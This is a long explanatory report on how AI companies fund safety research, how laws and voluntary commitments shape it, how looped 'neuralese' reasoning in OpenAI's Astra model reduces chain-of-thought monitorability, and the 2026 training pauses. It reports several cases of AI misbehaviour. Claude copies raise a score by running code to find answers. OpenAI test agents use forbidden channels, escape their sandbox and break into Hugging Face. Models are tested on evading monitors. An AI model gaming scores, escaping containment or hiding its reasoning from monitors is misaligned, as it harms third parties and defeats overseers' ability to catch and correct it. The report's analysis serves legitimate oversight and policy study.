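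Six per cent is still a lot of money by academic standards. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If half of that went to research and development (a guess, for illustration), safety research would have used six per cent of that half, or about $270 million of compute in six months.

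Estimates of staff are rougher. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson estimated that about 373 people worked full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent of more than 11,000 employees (Olson (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, as given in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*). OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI two or three. The percentage is a poor guide to how the companies divide their researchers, because the total includes lawyers and sales staff. Sales is also growing fast. Epoch AI found that over a year the share of job openings in sales and related work rose from 17 to 31 per cent at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 per cent at OpenAI.

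According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic has since reassigned dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment (making models act as intended), security, monitoring and safeguards. In November 2026 it said it was moving more than 100 others. Olson's figures imply that Anthropic and Google DeepMind together had only about 170 safety staff, so this is a large change if her count was roughly right. However, some of the reassigned employees will be protecting Anthropic's models from theft rather than making them behave well.

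In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log all their computing work and publish how much goes to each purpose. They think that simple logs would be too easy to manipulate, but that auditors with stronger methods could limit the error to about 6 per cent. That would be accurate enough to check a company that uses two thirds of its compute for capability research, but it might not be enough to check a safety share as small as Anthropic's.

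### Why competition may underfund safety

Suppose a safety project costs $100 million and would reduce the expected harm from AI accidents by $500 million. Five similar developers would each bear $10 million of that harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, and the public would bear the rest. A developer that pays for the project and publishes the results spends $100 million to gain $10 million, while each of its four rivals gains the same amount without paying. Sharing the cost would not solve the problem, because all five together gain only $50 million. An agreement among the companies can stop them from leaving the work to one another, but it gives them no reason to consider the $450 million benefit to the public.

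The project becomes worthwhile for the developer if it also improves the product. If the improvement adds $95 million in sales, the developer gains $105 million in total and will pay for the project alone.

Competition also discourages safety research, because a company that uses chips for safety experiments has fewer left for its next model. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, said that safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving, according to The State of AI. Investors do not always punish caution, though. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped when it announced a delay in November 2026. One day's share price is weak evidence, but it counts against the claim that financial markets make delay impossible.

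A company can also take compute for safety from its customers instead of from capability research. Gan (2026) models this choice in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Taking compute from customers gives them worse service now but does not change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research delays those capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait for better models. If customers would gain a great deal from the finished technology, taking compute from them does less harm than delaying the technology. If they would gain less, capability research should give up some compute too.

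In Gan's main example, moving compute from customers to safety research early reduces the probability of a catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. If the initial probability is 25 per cent, it falls to 14. Cutting capability research as well improves the result by less than one percentage point. Nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the danger, so these probabilities depend on the model's assumptions. But the comparison weakens the common excuse that a company can't do much more safety research without letting its rivals overtake it technically, as long as the company accepts some loss of business.

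### Which safety topics companies study

Much of what companies call safety research also helps them sell their products. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers like the ones they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method to make AI do what people want, and it later helped turn a program that continued text into ChatGPT. A monitor that stops an agent from deleting a customer's files also makes a product easier to sell. A company earns much less from studying how thousands of agents from different developers might interact, or from training a small model to be deceitful so that researchers can test ways to catch it.

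*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) sorted 80 papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024 by their approach to safety, and compared this research with the companies' incentives. It identified three approaches with few or no papers and little prospect of stronger commercial incentives: interactions between many agents, deliberately misaligned models built for study, and systems designed to be safe from the start. Its forecast was wrong about deliberately misaligned models. Anthropic has since published several prominent studies of them, so a company's own researchers can evidently get support for work with no obvious customer.

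*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers more papers, from January 2020 to March 2025. After adjusting for papers with authors at several institutions, it classed 255 of 1,272 corporate papers on generative AI (20 per cent) as safety and reliability research, compared with 14 per cent of academic papers. The companies concentrated on alignment and model testing. They published little about governance or risks that appear once a model is in use, and almost nothing about the safety of agents, although they were already selling them.

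A company that devotes 20 per cent of its papers to safety may devote far less than 20 per cent of its research effort to it. Companies have reason to keep more of their capability research secret, because publishing it helps their rivals, while publishing safety research improves their reputation. A capability project can also use far more compute per paper. The share of papers counted as safety research is also uncertain, because *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* had a language model classify each publication from its title alone. The paper warns against comparing Google DeepMind with the other two companies, because Google DeepMind's figures come from an index of papers, while the other companies' figures come from posts they chose for their websites.

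### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI created a superalignment team to work out, within four years, how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, was to lead it with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised to dedicate to the work 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then. Shapira, in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, describes this less exactly as 20 per cent of the company's compute.

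Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team into its wider research (Fortune, 2024). A few days later, Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) cited unnamed people who said the team never received the promised compute. OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, according to Quartz, and one person said the company had never settled whether its promise meant 20 per cent a year for four years or 5 per cent a year. A New Yorker investigation later put the team's share of compute at 1 to 2 per cent, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

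The wording of the promise made a large difference. Suppose that OpenAI's chips in July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year and that its capacity then doubled every year, giving 1,500 units over four years. Twenty per cent of that total would be 300 units, while 20 per cent of the original chips' work over the same period would be 80. Five per cent of the original chips' work each year would add up to only 20 units, or 1.3 per cent of the total. But even that reading would have given the team 5 per cent of OpenAI's compute in the first year. A team with 1 or 2 per cent was therefore getting less than any of these readings implied, unless OpenAI planned to provide most of the compute later.

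OpenAI didn't explain the refusals publicly in any detail. When US senators asked in 2024 whether it would keep the promise, it answered that it had committed the compute to AI safety "over a multi-year period". That answer covers all the company's safety work, not just the work of the team, which no longer existed, and OpenAI could argue that it has until 2027. Outsiders can't check whether it is keeping the promise because it doesn't publish accounts of how it uses its compute.

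Leike's explanation was that OpenAI had given the team too few resources and too little say over the company's work, Palazzolo reports in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name*. Other safety researchers also left. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned in April, told Fortune in August 2024 that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of highly capable future AI remained. Either OpenAI has hired many safety researchers since, or Olson's figure of about 200 includes kinds of work that Kokotajlo didn't count.

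A fixed share was a reasonable thing to promise. In Gan's tests of simple rules, committing to a share before anyone knew how well safety research would work had little downside, unless the safety work also advanced capability. But to be useful, OpenAI's promise needed to specify the total, the years and who would check, and it did not.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a more exact promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the safeguards were meant to keep risk at an acceptable level, and Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not provide them. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic would temporarily stop training stronger models if their growth "outstrips our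 ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures".

While the promise was in force, it probably influenced what Anthropic's researchers worked on. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the company could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons, so it applied the next level of safeguards, including classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. The policy worked somewhat like an emission standard that a government announces in advance, because the researchers knew what they would need and roughly when, although Anthropic had written this standard itself and could change it.

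In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its safety policy, under which it would publish safety plans and regular risk reports but no longer pause whenever its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Firstpost quotes the company's explanation that governments now put competitiveness and economic growth first and that discussions of safety "have yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level". Anthropic also argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would move ahead.

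Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and that some now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless. Some recalled Anthropic employees assuring them that the policy would bind the company even when keeping it became inconvenient.

Anthropic's argument about rivals has some force, but it applied equally in 2023, when OpenAI and Google were already ahead of it. If the promise depended on other companies or governments doing the same, Anthropic should have stated that condition prominently in the policy from the start. The change is good evidence for the kind of determinism that rests on rivalry, but it shows only that one company would not bind itself alone, not what that company would do under a rule that also bound its rivals.

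Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This legally protects directors who choose to spend money on safety but does not require them to spend any particular amount.

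In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the filing plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Yet Anthropic also disclosed in the filing that it had delayed training a new model by more than a month to protect it against theft (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*, 2026). So Anthropic still delays work without the old promise, but it chooses the conditions each time.

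### What the new laws require

Companies can abandon their own promises, so the obvious alternative is a law, but the US government has mostly opposed one. The Los Angeles Times article *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) describes a 308-word voluntary agreement, signed in September 2026, that asks the leading developers to follow safety protocols and monitor themselves. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, called it "no substitute for hard law". In December 2025, President Trump signed an order aimed at blocking state AI rules, but several states passed AI laws anyway.

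California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law does not require any safety research or set a minimum standard for the plan. A company may weaken its plan, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A promise to pause would be legally binding if a company included it in its plan, but only until the company removed it.

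New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires similar plans, gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and creates a state office to oversee them. The version that legislators first passed would also have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban could have created strong demand for safety research, because a company with a dangerous model would have had to make it safer before releasing it. The final act follows California's approach instead. Illinois's SB 315 is similar but relies more on outside audits. These audits can reveal that a company has ignored its plan, but they do not require anyone to develop better safeguards.

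The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models goes furthest. Companies can sign it voluntarily as a way to comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to identify serious risks, test for them with up-to-date methods, report incidents and, in many cases, let independent experts evaluate the model. They also agree to give the people responsible for managing risk enough staff, money and compute. Of the four, the code comes closest to regulating how a company divides its resources, but it does not specify how much is enough. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

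Nobody appears to have measured whether these laws changed what companies study. The companies have published the documents the laws require, but several had written similar plans before any law required them, and they were already concentrating on testing by early 2025. Studies of car makers found that emission standards encouraged invention when they demanded more than firms already achieved, and most of the requirements on AI companies do not demand more than the companies already do. The European code may be an exception for testing methods, because if regulators insist on the best available tests, companies will have some reason to keep developing better ones, though tests only reveal dangers and do not remove them.

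Public reporting could still have an indirect effect. If a state required every developer to publish its safety share, as Anthropic did for one week, customers and employees could compare companies. Developers might then relabel ordinary product work as safety, so the state would also need definitions and audits like those Dean and Larsen propose.

### Public and charitable grants

A government can pay other people to do safety research instead of requiring companies to do it. The UK's AI Security Institute runs one of the largest such efforts, the Alignment Project. It began in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, charities and companies, and offered grants of up to £1 million along with access to computing power. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and the first 60 projects, in eight countries, had been chosen.

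Charities have paid for much of the rest of the safety research. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 2025. In 2023, OpenAI and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt offered $10 million to academics, non-profits and students working on the same problems as OpenAI's superalignment team.

These sums are small compared with the companies' spending. In early 2026, Anthropic spent about $49 million a day on computing and infrastructure, more than the Alignment Project's total funding. But much safety research needs more thought than compute, and grants can pay for work on topics that companies neglect, such as interactions between many agents. Grants can also support researchers who expect their findings to embarrass a developer, though a fund partly financed by developers may find it harder to support such work.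 Outside researchers also often cannot study the newest models in as much detail as employees can.

Grants can redirect the research of the academics who receive them. Their effect on AI companies depends on whether the companies adopt the results, which they will do most readily when the results are cheap to use. A developer may also spend less on safety because someone else is paying for it. Outsiders could not detect this without several years of figures on the companies' spending.

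### Can AI make safety research cheaper?

OpenAI's superalignment team had planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, and then run many copies of it. Anthropic tested a version of this idea in an experiment published in April 2026. It gave nine copies of its Claude Opus 4.6 model a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. People may face the same difficulty when supervising systems more capable than themselves.

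The score measures how much of the gap between the two models a method closes. If the weak model answers 60 per cent of questions correctly and the strong model could reach 80 per cent with perfect training, a method that gets the strong model to 70 per cent scores 0.5. Human researchers reached 0.23 after a week. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 after five more days, working about 800 hours in total at a cost of roughly $18,000.

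The success was narrower than the score suggests. The best method gave no clear improvement when Anthropic tried it in training one of its commercial models. Some copies also raised their score without solving the problem, for example by running code to find the right answer instead of learning from the weak model. Anthropic had chosen a task with a clear numerical score, which much of alignment research lacks. For example, nobody can automatically score whether a model will stay honest in situations its developers have not imagined.

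Cheaper safety research would attract companies to some projects they now neglect. If automation cut the cost of the $100 million project in the earlier example to $8 million, a developer that gained only $10 million from it would pay for it. But automation also makes capability research cheaper. During the July week that Anthropic measured, AI-driven research and development used about 12 per cent of its research compute, twice as much as all safety work. A company that can run a thousand automated researchers still has to decide how many will work on safety, and its rivals can use theirs to speed up capability research.

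Automation eases the conflict only if it helps safety research more than capability research, and the opposite seems more likely at present. Capability researchers can often check a result by running a benchmark, while safety researchers may need people to judge whether a result means anything. Automation would more clearly benefit researchers outside the companies. The Alignment Project's £27 million could pay for about 2,000 such experiments at $18,000 each, if universities could get access to good enough models and find people to check the models' output.

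## Readable reasoning and OpenAI's change of architecture

Since 2024 the leading models have written out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it. This is one of the most useful safeguards. Most safety research takes chips, staff or time, but this safeguard took almost none because it was a by-product of making models more capable. In September 2026 news got out that OpenAI had built its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, with a method that makes a model cheaper to run but lets it reason more without writing anything down. A year earlier, researchers from several companies, including OpenAI, had asked developers to think carefully about such decisions. The case is therefore a fairly direct test of whether outside pressure can keep a company from using a profitable method.

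### Why models write out their reasoning

A language model produces text one token at a time. To choose each token, it passes numbers through a fixed stack of layers, each of which does one step of the calculation. The blog Astral Codex Ten puts the number of layers in today's best models at around 100. A model can't solve a problem in one pass if the problem needs more steps in a row than the model has layers. It can, however, write down an intermediate result, read it back in and carry on. These notes make up its chain of thought. If a problem takes 1,000 steps in a row, a model with 100 layers needs at least ten passes, so it has to write at least nine notes before it can answer. (Real models write far more than the minimum.)

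Models learn from human writing, so by default the notes are in ordinary language. They are also fairly candid. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers mostly reward a reasoning model for right answers without judging the reasoning itself, so the model gains nothing by making its reasoning look respectable. Models that cheated in tests often first wrote "Let's hack" or something equally plain. A second program, called a monitor, can read the notes and block a suspicious action, and investigators can read them afterwards. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, much of what outsiders know about the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face comes from the agents' own notes.

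A model's chain of thought never contains all of its reasoning, and the model can do easy tasks, which may include some harmful actions, without writing one. So a clean chain of thought is only weak evidence that a model is safe, though an incriminating one is good evidence that something is wrong.

OpenAI tried to keep its models' reasoning candid. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that the company has tried not to train models on what their reasoning looks like (Pachocki (2026)). A model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning might learn only to make it look harmless. OpenAI has largely kept to this restraint. It also hid the chain of thought from users of its first reasoning model, to avoid later pressure to tidy it up. Pachocki says a secondary, commercial motive was to stop rivals from training their own models on it.

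### What the 2025 paper asked for

The July 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues had 41 authors, including Pachocki, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere. They warned that monitorability, meaning how far a model's visible reasoning lets an overseer detect what it is doing, might not last. With more reinforcement learning, the reasoning could drift away from normal English, because nothing in the training rewards clear writing. Developers might also train on the reasoning directly, for instance to make it shorter, or change the architecture so that models could think at length in numbers without needing words.

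Their requests were mild. They wanted developers to find good ways to measure monitorability, publish the results in the safety document that accompanies a new model, and take them into account when deciding what to train and release. They suggested that a developer whose new architecture lacked readable reasoning consider whether to proceed and, if it released the model, document the decision. They did not promise to abstain from anything. They even cautioned against firm commitments to preserve the chain of thought in its current form, since training on the reasoning might improve a model's behaviour enough to justify some loss of readability.

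A company could do everything the paper asked and still adopt the new architecture. The paper was a much weaker form of pressure than the 1974 call for a moratorium on recombinant DNA, which named the experiments biologists should stop.

### How recurrent depth works

Engineers call OpenAI's method recurrent depth, or a looped transformer. In an ordinary model, the numbers pass through the layers once, from first to last, before the model writes a token. With recurrent depth, a later layer sends its output back to an earlier one, and the numbers go through the same layers again before the model writes anything. In Astral Codex Ten's example, a four-layer model goes through layers 2 and 3 three times, in the order 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, so four layers do eight steps of calculation. The output sent back is a list of thousands of numbers that researchers can't yet reliably translate into words.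 People have nicknamed this kind of reasoning "neuralese".

The main attraction of looping is that it saves memory. According to Understanding AI, a model with 100 layers looped twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200, while the company stores only 100. The number of loops matters much more than whether a model loops. On the 1,000-step problem, looping the 100 layers twice means the model needs at least five passes instead of ten and can manage with four notes instead of nine. If it looped them ten times, it could do all 1,000 steps in one pass and write no notes.

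Developers have reasons to limit how many times a model repeats its layers. Each loop takes computing time, so the model can write fewer tokens with a fixed amount of it. Repeating a layer also lets the model work longer on a problem without adding to what it knows. Finally, models learn to reason in words from what people have written, and there is no similar collection of reasoning in numbers.

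The blog's author asked Anthropic's Fable model to estimate how much capability looping adds. It estimated that doubling the layers by looping gains 0.03 of a model generation, while doubling them with real layers gains 0.25, about eight times as much. These figures are an AI model's guesses, not measurements. If they are roughly right, a developer that gave up looping would lose little capability and would mainly sacrifice the memory savings.

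### The dispute over Astra

The Information, a technology publication, reported on 1 September 2026 that Astra used recurrent depth, citing an anonymous source who knew about its development. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research, wrote that this, if true, might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Adler's statement exaggerates what the industry had agreed to, because the 2025 paper drew no such line.

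Other critics worried less about Astra than about its successors. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, warned that OpenAI could increase the looping so much that monitoring became impossible, according to Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, a Turkish summary of a TechCrunch article. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, found that several experts worried most about the precedent, because they expected other companies to copy the method and take it further.

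Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation, meaning the number of steps between one written token and the next, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that the model looped, but argued in effect that it looped too little to do without written reasoning. The blog post makes his argument easier to judge. GPT-2 had 48 layers and GPT-3 had 96, and nobody objected to the doubling. If GPT-4 had 120 layers (an invented figure, since OpenAI has never published the real one), Astra could do at most 240 steps per token. Another company could reach the same depth with a model of 240 ordinary layers, and that model's reasoning would be no easier to monitor.

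This is a good answer to anyone who objects to looping as such, but a weaker one to Shlegeris. Ordinary layers take more memory, which discourages companies from adding them, whereas a looped model can repeat its layers without storing anything more. Computing time still limits the number of loops, but less strictly as chips get faster.

On 3 September OpenAI released Astra to its first customers and reported in a safety document "a substantial decrease" in the model's monitorability compared with earlier models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* includes an excerpt from the document that shows the decrease across most lengths of output. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the evidence comes largely from tests in which researchers instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra otherwise behaves better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6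 Sol.

For example, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But a monitor with less visibility may also flag less. If it used to catch 80 per cent of serious cases and now caught only 40 per cent, the number of flags would halve even if behaviour had not changed. OpenAI also found improvements in other tests, so at least some of the difference is probably real.

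In an independent test cited by Understanding AI, Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.1 succeeded on 20 per cent of such tasks, which is odds of one to four, Astra would succeed on about 68 per cent. That is a large jump for a model whose computation is at most twice as deep as GPT-4's, so looping may not fully explain it.

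Pachocki has three other explanations. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools, and developers do have to supervise those messages. Models have also become better at controlling their own reasoning, and better initial training has made them much more capable without written reasoning. Recurrent depth could contribute to this last change, but he doesn't list it. Measuring its contribution would require training the same model with and without loops. OpenAI could do this on a small scale, but outsiders can't.

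### Did outside pressure limit the looping?

Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had deliberately limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. If so, concern about monitorability affected how far the company went, though not whether it adopted the method. OpenAI also had its own reason to be careful, because it relies on reading its agents' notes to catch misbehaviour. The costs of looping would have discouraged a company from going much further even if nobody had mentioned safety. To credit outside pressure, we would need to know how many loops OpenAI would have chosen on cost alone.

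By Barnett and colleagues' standard, looping should have been fairly easy to restrain because it has a fairly close substitute. A developer that wants more reasoning can instead let the model write more, which costs more but keeps the reasoning visible. (It can also add ordinary layers, but that reduces visibility in the same way as looping.) OpenAI adopted looping anyway, but no law or agreement prohibited it, and OpenAI's customers were complaining about the cost of using the best models. Its choice is therefore better evidence that a request without a penalty has little effect than that nobody could have stopped looping.

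### The dismissal of three researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had co-written the 2025 paper while working elsewhere. As employees, they had been pressing OpenAI for industry-wide commitments to preserve monitorability.

Korbak had been the main technical contact with METR, the non-profit OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, and gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was his warnings about monitorability. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked its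 secrets. He denied it. Wang said she was told only that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked, and when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes.

The three published an open letter on 8 October. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they denied being the source of The Information's report and said they had dealt with outsiders in coordination with board members and senior executives. They also asked for more than the 2025 paper had, writing that as long as companies rely on monitorability for safety, none of them should go ahead with developments that reduce it further.

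OpenAI answered the next day in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full. The company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It agreed with the letter that preserving monitorability requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company gave no further details of what the researchers had done.

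Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep personnel matters private, but it would also have reason to say little if it had dismissed people for their opinions. Drago argued that researchers have power over AI companies because so few people can do their jobs. But OpenAI could do without Korbak and Balesni, even though they led the best-known paper on the subject. Their remaining colleagues now have to guess how much contact with outside groups is safe, which makes it harder for a norm to spread between companies. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz expects the dismissals to discourage people from speaking, whichever account is right.

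### Was readable reasoning always too fragile?

Readable reasoning exists because of a limitation of the transformer that companies earn money by overcoming, and nobody designed this readability as a safeguard. In a November 2025 talk, Korbak himself called it a stroke of luck (Korbak (2025), *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*). OpenAI's own researchers warned that it might be fragile under different training or data, or even just in larger systems (Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*). Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture. On this view, a fight over recurrent depth could at best save the safeguard for a few years, and researchers should use those years to develop a more durable one.

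Readable reasoning has no good replacement yet. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a model is doing from the numbers inside it, has produced few practical ways to supervise models. Pachocki is hopeful about training monitors that read those internal numbers as well as the notes, but OpenAI is still developing them. If a replacement takes three years to build, a safeguard that lasts three more years is very useful. The dismissed researchers' demand is consistent with this, because it applies only while companies rely on monitorability. A company that found a better method could loop as much as it liked.

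### A norm, a report or a rule

The least demanding remedy is a voluntary norm among the leading developers. OpenAI says it wants one, and Pachocki has warned against a race to build models that can't be monitored. Rivals can't see one another's architectures, but they can test how well a released model solves problems without writing out its reasoning, as the independent testers did with Astra. A sharp improvement in that ability would at least give them reason to ask questions.

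Competition law is a less obvious obstacle. An agreement not to use a method that makes models cheaper could look like an agreement to sell worse products. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to reduce the quality of their products and the rate at which they improve, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September has no commitment on architecture, but under it the companies will meet regularly to set safety standards. The Center for AI Safety thinks this might in effect protect such discussions from antitrust claims, though that will remain uncertain until a court has considered it.

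Europe relies on reporting. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the EU's code of practice turns the 2025 paper's request into a filing to the AI Office, the body that oversees the most capable models. Regulators can then learn about a loss of monitorability without waiting for a leak. But a company chooses the architecture before it trains the model, and by the time it can report test results, it has already paid for the training. A report on the planned design before training would come early enough to change it, but nobody could yet say how readable the model would be, which makes this a small-scale case of Collingridge's dilemma.

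Some people want a binding rule. Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that capability advances must not come at the expense of scrutability (O'Keefe and Winter (2026)). They start from the incidents of 2026, in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into other organisations' systems. Accountability is a stronger reason than prevention to want readable reasoning, because a monitor has to catch an agent in time, while investigators can spend weeks on the agent's notes and can still use an incomplete record. The notes would not help them if the important reasoning was never written down.

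A ban on looping would be simple to write, but a company could get around it by adding ordinary layers instead. A limit on the number of steps between written tokens would apply equally to both designs. It would also have to cover models that pass numbers instead of words from one token to the next, which researchers have explored. Regulators would need access to the model's design, and the right limit would be hard to choose.

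They could instead set a minimum level of monitorability, like an emission standard, and leave the design to the company. A standard that required each new model to be at least as readable as the last could redirect research. Developers would have a reason to look for designs that gain capability without hiding more of the reasoning, such as the hybrids Korbak and colleagues suggested studying.

Such a standard would need a reliable measure. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a language model to grade the notes for legibility (whether a person can follow them) and coverage (whether they contain the reasoning that leads to the answer). This is cheap, but a company could train its models to write notes that score well, and the notes would then no longer reliably show how the models reasoned. Guan and colleagues propose a broader set of tests, which OpenAI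 has published for others to use. Korbak and colleagues wrote that even with a good test, nobody knew how much monitorability was enough.

Pachocki also favours legal requirements, at least in general terms. He wants companies' safety policies to become "widely mandated safety bars" that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce, and he hopes for voluntary slowdowns until then. As of December 2026, no government appears to have adopted a rule on model architecture or a minimum level of monitorability.

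### Other developers

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also discussed recurrent depth, according to Mynet's account of a report by The Information. As of December 2026, neither appears to have announced that it uses the method or promised not to. Fable 5.1's much weaker results without written reasoning suggest that Anthropic had not used the method as heavily in that model as OpenAI had in Astra, but they don't rule out a little looping. Outsiders might not notice if either company adopted the method now. They learned of Astra's design only because someone who knew about it talked to a reporter.

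## The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI kept Astra's new architecture despite criticism, but it twice stopped training its most capable models in the summer and autumn of 2026. Anthropic also stopped some of its training and testing. Both companies acted after AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Over a weekend in July, AI agents broke into its internal systems, and the company later reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were, and said it had told law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach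 of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI had been testing how well several of its models could hack, with their safeguards reduced. The agents being tested communicated through channels they had no permission to use, found a way out of the test environment onto the internet, and entered other companies' systems. OpenAI said that an unreleased research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible.

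OpenAI might have prevented this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The behaviour had emerged by May, and OpenAI concluded that its alignment had failed as much as its security (CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*). This affects how long a company needs to pause, because engineers can often close a security hole in days, but a model that will attack whatever keeps it from a good score may need different training.

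OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate, and they published a 91-page analysis in August. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which left out most of the weeks in which it had missed the warnings.

### OpenAI's August pause

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored restricted code execution, then decided case by case what else could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a larger pause. The company had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

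OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations, as well as other research and work on products for customers, according to Fortune (2026). The halt was therefore much narrower than the phrase "OpenAI paused training" suggests.

The attack was only one of the reasons OpenAI gave. On 7 August it had also announced that Astra, which had played no part in the attack, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance. The policy required stronger safeguards during development as well as before release, so OpenAI slowed Astra's development and release.

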